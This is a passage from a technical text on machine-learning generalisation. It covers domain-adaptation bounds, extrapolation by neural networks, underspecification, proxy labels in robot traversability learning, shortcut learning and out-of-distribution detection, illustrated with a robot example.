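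The divergence can be estimated without any far labels, because it depends only on where rules disagree. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues showed that a divergence of this kind can be computed by training a classifier to distinguish near inputs from far ones. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. Computing λ does take far labels, because λ includes the error of a rule on far inputs. It can therefore change without any change in the robot's data. For example, if the green grass were growing on a bog, the better of the two rules would have a combined error of 0.05 instead of 0. If, in addition, all the flat brown ground far away were deep mud that looked dry to the camera, λ would be 0.55.

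The bound can also become uninformative for large neural networks. Distant patches of an image are blurrier than near ones, and a flexible enough network can detect the blur. H then contains pairs of rules that agree on every near patch and disagree on every far one. This makes half the divergence equal to 1, so the bound guarantees only that the far error is at most 100%.

### The impossibility theorems

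A bound can be loose, so a better method might do better than it suggests. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues therefore asked what any learning method could guarantee, given trusted near labels and unlimited unlabelled far inputs. They considered the assumptions of covariate shift, a small divergence and a small λ.

Their first two theorems show that covariate shift does not guarantee a low far error, even when combined with a small λ (the first theorem) or a small divergence (the second). In both cases they construct near and far distributions for which, for any learning method and any sample size, some labelling satisfies the assumptions but has at least a one-half probability of giving the method a far error of at least one half, which is no better than random guessing between two categories.

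A simple version of the second construction uses a row of 100 numbered sites. The odd-numbered sites all have the trusted label 0. The even-numbered sites make up the far range. The rules in H are cutoffs, as before, so two rules disagree on a continuous stretch of sites. Any such stretch contains nearly equal shares of the odd and even sites, so the divergence is tiny.

Suppose every even site is 0 in one possible world and 1 in another. Covariate shift holds in both, because no site is both odd and even, so none can have conflicting labels. As in the earlier case of two target rules with identical demonstrations, the learner sees the same data in both worlds and must answer the same way, so its error rate is at least one half in one of them. λ is 0 in the first world, while in the second no cutoff does well on both odd and even sites, but the learner cannot tell which world it is in.

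Most people would guess that the even sites are also 0, and in most real rows of sites they would probably be right. The theorem allows for this, but it shows that covariate shift and similarity alone cannot justify the guess. Covariate shift is a weaker assumption than it sounds, because it restricts only inputs that can occur in both ranges, and in a large input space hardly any exact input recurs.

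The bound shows that a small divergence and a small λ are together enough for generalisation from the near range to the far range. Assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing, and that assumption can't replace either condition. The designer can check only the divergence, because estimating λ requires reliable far-range labels.

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, a later paper by Ben-David and Urner, shows that even under stronger assumptions, the total sample size needed for adaptation can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. It also shows that in some settings most of that sample can be unlabelled far inputs, with no more near labels than ordinary learning would need. So unlabelled far data can help, but only when some assumption connects it to the labels.

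### What neural networks do outside their data

The theorems allow a classifier to do anything in the far range, but real networks are more predictable because their structure and training limit what they do.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They proved that the network's output soon approaches a straight line as the input moves away from the origin in any fixed direction. The proof covers two-layer networks that are infinitely wide and train in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside the training range (R² above 0.99).

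A network that learns y = x² from examples between −1 and 1 can follow the curve closely in that range. The curve has a slope of 2 at x = 1. If the network continues in a straight line at that slope, it predicts 5 at x = 3, where the correct answer is 9. More examples between −1 and 1 would improve the fit there but would not change the straight line outside that range.

These networks can extrapolate correctly if the true relationship is linear and the training data extend in every direction from the origin. Xu and colleagues linked the second condition to misleading correlations. If camels appear only in deserts in a set of photographs, some combinations of animal and background are missing, so the data do not extend in every direction. The robot's near cells also fail this condition because they contain no flat green ground and no upright brown ground.

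The right built-in structure can make up for missing data. Xu and colleagues found that networks designed to operate on graphs could solve problems such as finding shortest paths on graphs larger than any in training, if the designers built the appropriate non-linear step into the network. Building it in hardly mattered within the training range, because a plain network could approximate the step there. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares a plain network with one that has rotational symmetry built in, on a simulated task of pushing an object into position. Over five training runs, the plain network's error grew by between 4.5 and 15.2 degrees on orientations outside the training data, while the symmetric network's error changed by between −3.8 and +0.3 degrees. The designers could build in the right symmetry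 because they already knew that turning the whole scene doesn't change the physics.

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, also fail beyond their training range. In *SSA* (2025), small transformers learned to infer a linear function from examples in the prompt. They did well with coefficients of the size used in training, but their error rose sharply as the coefficients grew, even though the functions were still linear.

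Pixel values have a fixed maximum, so unfamiliar images are rarely just scaled-up versions of familiar ones. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found across eight image and text datasets that predictions often drifted towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best single prediction for all inputs, which for a classifier is the proportion of each category in the training labels.

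Their explanation is that a network's layers respond strongly to patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal weakens as it passes through the layers. The output then comes mostly from the network's biases, the fixed numbers that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the networks they examined, running the biases alone through the last layers produced an output close to the best constant answer.

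If a classifier trained on the robot's near cells drifted this far, it would give every strange patch a 60% chance of being passable, because 600 of the 1,000 near cells were. A planner that accepted anything above 50% would drive onto any such patch. The 60% comes only from the mix of ground near the robot, so a robot that had started in thick bush would treat strange patches as impassable by default. Kang and colleagues used the same tendency by choosing a training objective for which declining was the best constant answer, which made networks decline unfamiliar inputs more often.

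The drift has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues deliberately altered images to fool a classifier, the internal signal grew stronger and the predictions moved away from the constant. Speckled noise accidentally had a similar effect on a network trained to estimate age from photographs of faces. It raised the estimates, and Kang and colleagues suggested that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A brown rock may well be another exception. If the network relies on brown as evidence of passable ground, a brown rock provides plenty of it, so there is no reason to expect the signal to fade.

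### Underspecification in trained systems

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed that these choices matter in practice. They called a training process *underspecified* if it could return many different predictors that score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

They distinguished this from a more familiar failure, in which the rule that performs best on the training data is the wrong one. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. If the training photographs include these marks, a classifier that relies on them scores better than one that ignores them, but fails on patients no doctor has marked. In an underspecified problem, such as the robot example, a good rule does just as well on the training distribution as a bad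 one, and training may produce either.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrated this with a standard epidemic model that has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in the outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference, not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 per day with D = 2 days both give growth of 0.2 per day, with cases doubling about every three and a half days. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 4.5%. The paper showed that the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start. Epidemiologists deal with this by estimating D from other evidence, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious.

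In another example, using real medical data, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions of a model that predicts pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so each version used a different representative from each group. The versions performed about equally well on British people, who had supplied the training data. Their performance varied much more on people the study classed as non-British, and how a version ranked on British people barely predicted how it ranked on non-British people (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship).

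D'Amour and colleagues retrained the same deep network many times, changing only the random seed, the number that controls arbitrary choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Fifty copies of one image classifier all scored close to 75.9% on the ordinary test, but such copies differed substantially in how they handled other kinds of images.

Newer systems show the same pattern. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports on a speech-recognition system built on a language model and trained with six seeds. On held-out recordings from the same source as the training data, the six word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that researchers should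 require more evidence before claiming that one model beats another, because results vary between seeds and the gap between two single training runs may be due to chance.

Retraining with new seeds is an easy test, but only a large spread between runs is informative. In the linear model above, with colour recorded as ±2 and the weights starting from zero, every run ends at the colour rule, so the runs agree perfectly and are all wrong about grass and rocks. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) found a related problem in models that write computer programs, although the missing information was in the request rather than the training labels. The researchers made programming tasks ambiguous and asked for ten solutions to each. On one benchmark, all ten programs behaved the same way for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the ambiguous tasks, depending on the model. A user relying on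 disagreement to detect ambiguous requests would have had no warning on those tasks.

### Changing the description of the input

Whether a far input lies outside the near support depends on how the system describes inputs. For example, with Hadsell and colleagues' distance-normalised strips, a far bush may fall among inputs that already have trusted labels. On this view, missing support is a fault in the description that a better description would fix.

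This is partly right, and near-to-far learning depends on it. But overlap is easy to create by throwing information away, and near labels can't show which information is safe to lose. Suppose the robot records only the colour of each cell, or only whether it is flat. Either way, every far cell now looks like some near cell:

| What the robot records | Largest weight | Half the divergence | λ | Far error of rules that fit |
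|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and flatness | undefined | 0.20 | 0 | 0% to 20% |
| Colour only | 1.13 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Flatness only | 1.08 | 0.05 | 0 | 0% |

(The divergence and λ are for all the rules that can be written in terms of what the robot records.)

The colour-only and flatness-only robots look equally good to the designer, because both have small weights, a small divergence and no near errors. They differ in λ, which the designer can't observe. The covariate shift assumption also fails for the colour-only robot. All nearby brown cells are passable, but only 91% of distant ones are, because the description merges rocks with flat ground. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out more generally that when a network is trained to make two sources of data look alike, a description that loses information can suit the labelled source better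 than the unlabelled one, and the resulting error is unobservable.

Distance normalisation is a sound choice because the reason for it doesn't come from the labels. Camera geometry guarantees that an object looks smaller as it gets farther away, but distance doesn't make a bush any easier to drive through. Size in the image is therefore safe to discard, but there is no comparable law for colour.

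### The appeal to regularity

A more basic objection is that the argument would rule out extrapolation, which people and scientists do all the time. The impossibility theorems rely on labellings chosen to defeat the learner, and labels in nature aren't chosen that way. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues accept that adaptation clearly works in practice, and the LAGR robots did find better routes with their long-range classifiers.

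*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) presents a precise version of this objection for linear models, which goes back to Shimodaira's analysis. If the true relationship is linear, a model fitted to near data alone, without importance weights, can predict far outcomes almost as well as the noise allows. Its excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n examples. Weighting is for models that are too simple to be right everywhere and have to give up accuracy in one place to gain it in another.

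The result requires near data that vary enough to determine every coefficient. In the robot example, the shape rule is exactly linear in colour and flatness, but the near labels don't identify it because colour and flatness never vary separately. The data determine only the sum of the two coefficients, just as data from the early epidemic determine only β − 1/D.

So an assumption of regularity helps when it is specific, known from some other source, and strong enough to exclude the competing rules. The assumption that the world is regular is too weak, because "brown ground is passable" and "flat ground is passable" are both regular. A preference for simple rules can't separate them either, since each uses one feature. Knowing that the robot's wheels respond to the shape and firmness of the ground, and not to its colour, would separate them. An engineer has to build this knowledge of mechanics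 into the system or collect data that reveal it.

### Models that have already seen the far range

The last objection is that engineers now rarely train a network from scratch on a thousand labelled cells. They start with a large model already trained on an enormous collection of images or text, then adapt it with the trusted labels. That collection probably included many green lawns and brown boulders, so the model may already have been trained on inputs like those in the far range, even though the trusted labels don't cover them.

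Of the three objections, the one that most weakens the practical conclusion is that other data can supply combinations missing from the near range. A model trained on data in which colour and shape vary separately can represent them separately, and one trained on text about boulders may associate them with obstacles. Several rules may still fit the near-range labels, but which one the model learns then reflects facts about the world, whereas for the linear model it depended on the choice of units.

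Pre-training data can include an input without a trusted label for it, though. A photograph of a lawn doesn't show whether this particular robot can cross it. Captions and articles come closer, but they describe what their writers saw or believed, usually without measurements such as wheel slip. The near labels therefore have to connect what the model has learned to the property the designer wants. A pre-trained model may represent "flat", "brown" and "looks like a path" equally well, and near labels that fit all three don't determine which one it should use.

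The speech experiment is direct evidence that pre-training does not remove this freedom. All six runs in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* started from the same pre-trained weights. They could differ only in the order of the training examples, which units were randomly switched off during training, and small variations in how the hardware adds numbers. Those differences were enough to spread the error rates on the other recordings over more than eight points. Six runs of one system can't show how common such a spread is, but they do show that models with the same pre-trained starting point and nearly identical scores on familiar data can behave quite differently on unfamiliar data.

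## Proxy labels: when looking alike stands in for being alike

When labels for nearby ground don't settle how to label distant ground, designers often add the distant labels themselves. They may mark distant ground as passable because it looks like ground the robot has already crossed. This gives the classifier much more training data, and the robot often drives better. But these labels are based on appearance rather than on whether the robot can cross the ground, so they are wrong wherever the two disagree.

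### What makes a label a proxy

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish the outcome that people care about but cannot observe from the recorded variable that a model predicts in its place. For instance, a hospital may want to know how much medical need a patient has, but train a model to predict the cost of care. Cost is the proxy label for need.

Every label is a proxy in the loose sense that no measurement matches its object exactly. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) describes a narrower, more useful sense, in which the label and the target are different kinds of property, such as cost and illness. Colour and traversability are also different kinds of property.

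Proxy labels differ from noisy ones because their errors follow a pattern. Suppose a designer labels the 1,000 far cells in the robot example by colour and gets 200 (20%) wrong, all of them grass or rocks. Random flips at the same rate would spread the errors evenly, so about 40 of the 50 rocks would still have the right label, and a classifier could learn from them that rocks are impassable. Labelling by colour gets all 50 rocks wrong, and would get another 5,000 wrong too.

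*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) suggests that researchers often assume a proxy differs from the true label only by random noise, which would be harmless. Its example is rearrest as a proxy for reoffending. If police patrol one district more heavily than another, the same conduct leads to more arrests there, and a larger dataset won't remove the difference. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) shows that in linear regression, proxy errors correlated with the inputs and the true outcome systematically distort the predictions.

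Proxy labels are given to a model by its designers to learn from. A *shortcut feature* is something the model uses, and it can pick one up even when all its labels are correct.

Proxy labels also differ from the measures Goodhart's law describes, which stop being good measures once people make them targets. People find ways to raise such a measure without improving what it stood for, and tampering with a sensor is an extreme case. A proxy label can fail even when nobody tries to exploit it.

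### Two ways to the same mistake

Suppose a robot classifies a brown rock as passable. This may be a *shortcut error*, in which the labels were correct but training produced a rule that relies on colour. Or it may be a *labelling error*, in which the designer labelled distant brown things as passable and the classifier learned to reproduce those labels.

An engineer can look for either error by applying the original labelling method to new ground and comparing the results with the classifier's predictions. The outcome depends on the labelling method. For the 1,000 far cells, the rates of disagreement are:

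| Labels used for the check | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stereo measurements taken on arrival | 20% | 0% |
| Labels assigned by colour | 0% | 20% |

The engineer can find a shortcut error by checking against stereo labels, as long as the check includes some grass or rocks. Checking against colour labels won't reveal a labelling error, however many cells are included, because the labels contain the same mistake. It would also lead the engineer to throw away the better rule.

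### Shortcuts learned from correct labels

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on test data from the training distribution but fails on data that differ systematically from it. One example is a three-layer network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fitted the labels: one based on shape, one on the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and one on position. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and category.

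The rule the network learned depended partly on its design. Every pixel had its own connection to the next layer, so the network could associate a category with a location in the image. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have learned this shortcut.

They also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, the classifier could predict it fairly well from the hospital alone.

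Texture can also be a shortcut. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos et al. (2018) showed a standard image classifier a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin. Its top answer was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%. The same type of network learned to rely on shape when trained on images with altered textures, so the reliance on texture came partly from the training data.

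*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested what happens when one usable feature is much simpler than another. Each input joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, and both halves indicated the category. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers randomised the digits, the networks did no better than chance, while randomising the photographs had no effect. The photographs were informative too, since one of the four networks, GoogLeNet, scored 95.4% on the photograph task alone.

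Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that this evidence came from partly artificial datasets, where features are easier to define. They proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. Real images are messier, but the experiment does suggest that a robot's classifier will often rely on colour rather than shape. A single pixel shows the colour of the ground, while judging whether the ground is flat means comparing many pixels.

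Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, still take shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 misleading patterns and found that even the best models often relied on them. Extra training on synthetic examples helped with patterns the models had not seen, but lowered overall performance. *MVI-Bench* (2025), which compares answers to normal and misleading images, attributes part of the difficulty to training labels that give answers without reasons.

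Two papers from the second half of 2026, *SPELUNKA* and *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*, describe the problem as current. But the models tested on SpuriVerse date from mid-2025 or earlier, so those results don't show how often today's strongest models make such mistakes.

The best-known example of shortcut learning, a military neural network that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks, is probably a legend. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of the story and finds no primary source for any of them.

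### Wild Visual Navigation: spreading labels by resemblance

Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation*, built a system that learns from a few minutes of driving by a human operator. The robot, a four-legged ANYmal, first scores the ground on its own path by comparing the speed the operator commanded with the speed it achieved:

error = ½ [(difference in forward speed)² + (difference in sideways speed)²]

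score = sigmoid(−k × (error − threshold)),

where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and k sets how sharply the score drops. Take k = 20 and a threshold of 0.1 for illustration. If the operator commands 1 metre per second straight ahead and the robot manages 0.8, the error is 0.02 and the score is 0.83. If it manages only 0.2, the error is 0.32 and the score is 0.01.

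Speed is itself a proxy, since a robot might keep its pace across thin ice. Frey and colleagues list this as a limitation of the system, as does the longer follow-up *Wild Visual Navigation* (2024).

The path covers only a narrow strip of each image, so the system uses appearance to decide how to treat the rest:

1. It projects the path onto images the robot took earlier.
2. It divides each image into 100 segments of similar colour and describes each with 90 numbers, using a vision network trained on unlabelled images.
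3. It gives each segment on the path the average score of the path there, and gives all other segments a score of 0, meaning impassable.
4. It trains a small network to compress and reconstruct the descriptions of driven segments. If the network reconstructs an undriven segment well, that segment resembles driven ground, and its confidence c is close to 1.
5. It trains the traversability classifier with a penalty of (prediction − score)² for driven segments and (1 − c) × prediction² for undriven ones.

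An undriven segment that looks just like the path has c = 1 and adds no penalty, so the classifier can give it the same high score as the path. A segment that looks unlike anything the robot has crossed has c near 0, so the classifier learns to give it a low score.

The designers choose how much resemblance is enough. Suppose a segment's reconstruction error is four standard deviations above the average for driven ground. The segment's confidence is 0.14 at the system's usual setting and would be 0.41 at a looser one. Frey and colleagues used the looser setting in one of three trials on a park footpath, and also doubled the false-positive rate they allowed. In that trial, the robot left the path for very muddy grass that looked similar, and the operator had to steer it back.

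Frey and colleagues also tested a version that treated all undriven ground as impassable, even where it resembled driven ground, and compared it with a version that used the confidence weighting above. The table shows each version's accuracy against the system's automatic labels and against labels an operator drew by hand.

| Test area | Simple, automatic labels | Weighted, automatic labels | Simple, operator's labels | Weighted, operator's labels |
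|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside | 87.5% | 84.8% | 65.5% | 74.0% |
| Forest | 90.2% | 88.1% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| Grassland | 87.8% | 86.7% | 63.6% | 69.0% |

In all three places, the simple version scored higher against the automatic labels but lower against the operator's labels. A team that had only the automatic labels would have chosen the worse version. The full system, which also adjusts its cutoff for "passable" during training, scored between 78% and 82% against the operator's labels. Those labels are an expert's judgement of images, so they could also be wrong about ground that looks safe but isn't.

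### V-STRONG: labelling whole segments

*V-STRONG* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) spreads labels using the outlines of objects and patches of terrain. The vehicle's path provides a few points of driven ground in each image. The Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network that outlines objects in images, returns the region containing those points. V-STRONG treats points inside the region as examples of passable ground and learns to distinguish them from points outside it. This assumes that all parts of one object or patch are about equally easy to cross.

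The assumption helped on RELLIS-3D, a public set of off-road images with hand-drawn labels. Adding the regions raised the AUC from 0.920 to 0.959. Without them, the model had marked passable ground to the left and right of the path as hard to cross. But Jung and colleagues observed that wrong regions, though very few, harmed training. One wrong region can mislabel a large area.

They then trained a model only on trails in Washington State and tested it in California. They planned routes over its predictions and counted collisions with dangerous objects on a hand-labelled map. In the Mojave Desert, the collision rate was 0.001, the same as for a model trained there. On grassy hills, it was 0.092, compared with 0.056 for a model trained on local data. Briefly training the Washington model on ten local images lowered its rate to 0.048. The link between appearance and traversability carried over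 well to the desert but less well to the grassy hills, and no one could have predicted this difference from the Washington data alone.

### FLINT: comparing the strategies

*FLINT* (Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of turning a driven path into labels, using the same vision network and the same 49 recorded drives. The *path-only* method marks as passable only the strip the vehicle drove over in the next two seconds. The *cluster* method groups similar-looking patches and labels each group by its overlap with the path. The *segment* method labels a whole segment as passable if the path covers at least 5% of it, so up to 95% of the segment may get its label from resemblance alone. A fourth model was trained on 2,952 hand-labelled images.

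Bonilla and colleagues tested all four on RELLIS-3D, then on a small wheeled robot that drove the same route with each model on the same day.

| Labels | AUC on RELLIS-3D | Share of route driven autonomously | Interventions | Longest stretch without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-only | 0.639 | 87.5% | 8 | 197 m |
| Cluster | 0.948 | 97.7% | 3 | 810 m |
| Segment | 0.956 | 99.0% | 3 | 398 m |
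| Human | 0.985 | 96.3% | 7 | 280 m |

Spreading labels to similar-looking areas clearly beat leaving them on the path, but the size of the benefit is less certain. V-STRONG reached 0.920 on the same benchmark without its regions, far above the 0.639 here, so other differences between the systems also affect the scores. The path-only method also omits the confidence weighting used in Wild Visual Navigation, so its low score is weak evidence of how that system would perform.

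The comparison with human labels is weaker evidence. If the segment model and the human-labelled model were equally reliable, a split of ten interventions at least as uneven as 3 to 7 would happen about a third of the time. The counts also include cases where the terrain estimate was correct but the planner had no view round a bend. Bonilla and colleagues report that the field and benchmark rankings agree, but this is true only of the order of the three automatic methods. The human-labelled model came first on the benchmark and behind the segment model in the field.

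The training drives came from an all-terrain vehicle, but Bonilla and colleagues tested a smaller robot. They warn that a vehicle able to crush a bush will label it as passable, which will be wrong for a robot that can't. One route on one day may not have included many such bushes.

### Ground the robot never tries

Robots and their drivers avoid ground that looks bad, so labels taken from driven paths include almost no impassable ground. They also leave out passable ground that looks bad, such as tall grass. If designers treat undriven ground as impassable, a classifier trained on those labels will avoid tall grass, and the next set of drives won't include any either.

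More driving under the same rule does not break this loop. Guerdan and colleagues discuss the same problem, called *selective labels*, in human decisions. For example, a lender that rejects an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid the loan.

Trying ground at random would break the loop, but it is risky. If the robot in the worked example drives onto 15 far cells chosen at random, it has a 91% chance of reaching at least one patch of passable grass, which would correct the colour rule, and a 54% chance of hitting at least one rock.

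A human driver can supply the missing experience more safely. In a forest test, Frey and colleagues' operator walked the robot through high grass that two methods based on the shape of the terrain had classified as an obstacle, and Wild Visual Navigation learned that the grass was passable. In the footpath trials, the operator kept to the gravel, and the system learned to avoid grass, as intended, even though the robot could walk on it. Driven-path labels therefore record where someone chose to go, which depends on both what the robot can cross and what the driver wants.

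### Learning from passable examples alone

One-class learning works without examples of impassable ground. It trains a model to recognise one category, here driven ground, and treats anything that looks different as possibly impassable.

*Self-Supervised Traversability Prediction by Learning to Reconstruct Safe Terrain* (Schmid, Atha and colleagues, 2022) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The researchers trained it only on the parts of images that their vehicle later drove over. It should rebuild similar ground well, so a large reconstruction error signals risk.

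Schmid and colleagues collected 2,000 images at each of two sites in California, the Arroyo Seco and the Mojave Desert. Models trained on the Arroyo images had an AUC of about 0.82 there, but only 0.54 to 0.60 in the Mojave. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Shadows were a major source of error, and the models rated around 60% of shadowed ground as high-risk. Part of the measured error may come from the test, because it scored the models on whether they separated bare ground from vegetation, and some of the Mojave vegetation was passable.

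*Learning Off-Road Terrain Traversability with Self-Supervisions Only* (Seo, Sim and Shim, 2023) describes two further weaknesses of autoencoders. An autoencoder can reconstruct some unfamiliar things well, which makes an obstacle look safe, and it reconstructs fine detail badly, which makes rough but passable ground look dangerous. Seo and colleagues instead used *positive-unlabelled learning*, which treats undriven ground as a mixture of passable and impassable. Their network learned what driven ground looked like and also grouped the undriven pixels by similarity, so that it had to represent differences among them.

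On snowy ground, this method had an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.812 for the autoencoder. A network trained on about 1,000 hand-labelled images of paved and unpaved roads scored 0.973 on unpaved roads but only 0.759 on snow. Automatic labels have an advantage here because a team can collect them in a new season just by driving.

All of these methods still rely on appearance. A one-class model that described ground only by its colour would accept the brown rock as familiar and reject the green grass as unfamiliar, making the same 200 mistakes as the colour rule. Better features help only if they separate the rock from the ground it resembles.

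### When a proxy is safe to extend

A proxy is safe to extend if the mechanism linking it to the property works in both ranges and nothing in the far range produces one without the other. This amounts to the covariate shift assumption with the proxy as the only input, and colour alone does not satisfy that assumption in the robot example.

If the ground near the robot is brown because traffic has worn away the plants, the traffic has also packed down the soil. The brown colour and the firm surface then have a common cause, and a brown track 70 metres away is probably passable for the same reason. But colour can also have causes that don't affect traversability. A rock is brown because of its minerals, and rain can turn short grass green without making it an obstacle.

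V-STRONG's regions rely instead on shared origin. All of a continuous patch of gravel usually has the same origin, so its surface is likely to be similar throughout, unless water collects at one end. In FLINT, whether a vehicle can drive through a bush with a given appearance depends on the vehicle's weight and power, so the labels can be wrong for a smaller robot, even on the same ground.

Relearning the proxy continually, as Stanley did with road colour, protects against gradual changes, such as a road turning from sand to gravel. It doesn't help with a brown rock on the road, because the rock can be as close as the ground that supplied the label.

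An engineer might look for exceptions to a proxy, before any labels reveal them, by considering how the proxy arises. For example, medical cost follows medical need among patients who can get care, because illness leads to treatment and treatment costs money. Knowing this, the engineer can predict that a sick patient who can't reach a clinic will need care but have no bills, and can then check whether the model will serve many such patients.

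## Detecting far-range errors without far-range labels

Engineers can't count a classifier's far-range errors without far-range labels. But they usually have plenty of unlabelled far-range inputs and the classifier's answers to them, which they can check for signs of error. Some methods flag individual inputs that look unlike the training data or receive low-confidence answers. Others estimate the overall error rate in the far range, or abstain where the near-range labels don't determine the answer.

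### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A classifier can be wrong about a familiar input and right about an unfamiliar one. Suppose a robot uses the colour rule. The rule misclassifies a brown rock whose colour is common in the robot's training images, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs could miss this error. Flat brown ground at dusk may look unlike anything in those images, so the detector could flag it even if the classifier gets it right.

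Researchers distinguish *out-of-distribution detection*, which looks for inputs from a different source than the training data, from *failure detection*, which looks for wrong predictions. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for out-of-distribution detection generally did worse at detecting failures.

Much of the work on out-of-distribution detection concerns new categories, such as an aeroplane shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. Any label the classifier gives the aeroplane is wrong, so it makes sense to flag the input. A patch of far ground still has a correct label, passable or impassable, and the classifier may well predict it.

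### Confidence and distance

Most classifiers compute a score for each category and turn the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If the scores for "passable" and "impassable" are 3 and 0, the probability of "passable" is e³/(e³ + e⁰) = 20.1/21.1, or 95%. The simplest confidence-based detector uses the largest probability as the classifier's confidence and flags any input whose confidence is below a threshold. Engineers often set the threshold so that 95% of near inputs pass.

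In the linear model from the robot example, whether a confidence threshold catches far-range errors depends on the choice of units, even when the near labels are the same. The model computed a × colour + b × flatness, and near cells scored +1 or −1. Suppose the engineer multiplies that score by 3 before applying the softmax, with 0 as the score for "impassable". Near cells then have a confidence of 95%. With a = b = ½, grass and rocks score 0 and have a confidence of 50%, so a threshold of 80% flags all 200. When the engineer records colour as ±2, the model follows the colour rule, and grass and rocks score −0.6 and +0.6. Their confidence is 86%, so the threshold flags none of the 200 wrong answers.

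Distance-based detectors look inside the network instead:

1. The engineer runs the near inputs through the network and records their features, here the numbers in the last layer before the output.
2. For each category, the engineer computes the average features μ, and for all categories together a covariance matrix Σ.
3. For a new input with features e(x), the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest average, the smallest value of (e(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ).
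4. It flags the input if that distance exceeds a threshold.

Stanley applied this measure to road colours, but here the network's features replace red, green and blue. Suppose the features are colour and flatness, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 within a category. Passable ground averages (1, 1), bush averages (−1, −1), and a brown rock lies at (1, −1). The rock is 10 standard deviations from both averages, so the detector flags it. If the network has kept only colour, the rock's distance from the passable average is zero, and the detector doesn't flag it.

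Keeping more features can instead make the detector rate safe ground as unusual. If the detector also uses brightness, which has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the near images, flat brown ground that is 1 unit darker at dusk is also 10 standard deviations from the average. The detector then rates the ground and the rock as equally unusual. To separate them, the engineer would need to know that flatness affects traversability and brightness doesn't.

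### The case against these detectors

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that no adjustment to the formulas can fix such faults. A classifier trained only to separate its own categories need not learn what separates them from everything else. Its confidence reflects uncertainty about which known category to choose, and feature distance measures how unusual the network's internal values are, so neither measures whether the input came from a different source.

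In a small demonstration, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs much the same features as cats. Using the Mahalanobis distance to pick out the dogs therefore gave an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. An "oracle" was also trained on labelled examples of both familiar and new images, to see how well any feature-based method could do. Even with DINOv2, a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, the oracle fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUC on a difficult set of new images.

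Irrelevant features like brightness caused much of the remaining error. When Li and colleagues calculated the distance using only the most useful features, the AUC rose by more than 10 points on average. But they needed the new images to choose those features, and features that improved detection on one set of new images made it worse on others.

Confidence was no better at detecting unfamiliar images. Across 14 image classifiers, confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. There were also false alarms, because a familiar photograph containing several objects often gets low confidence when more than one label would be right.

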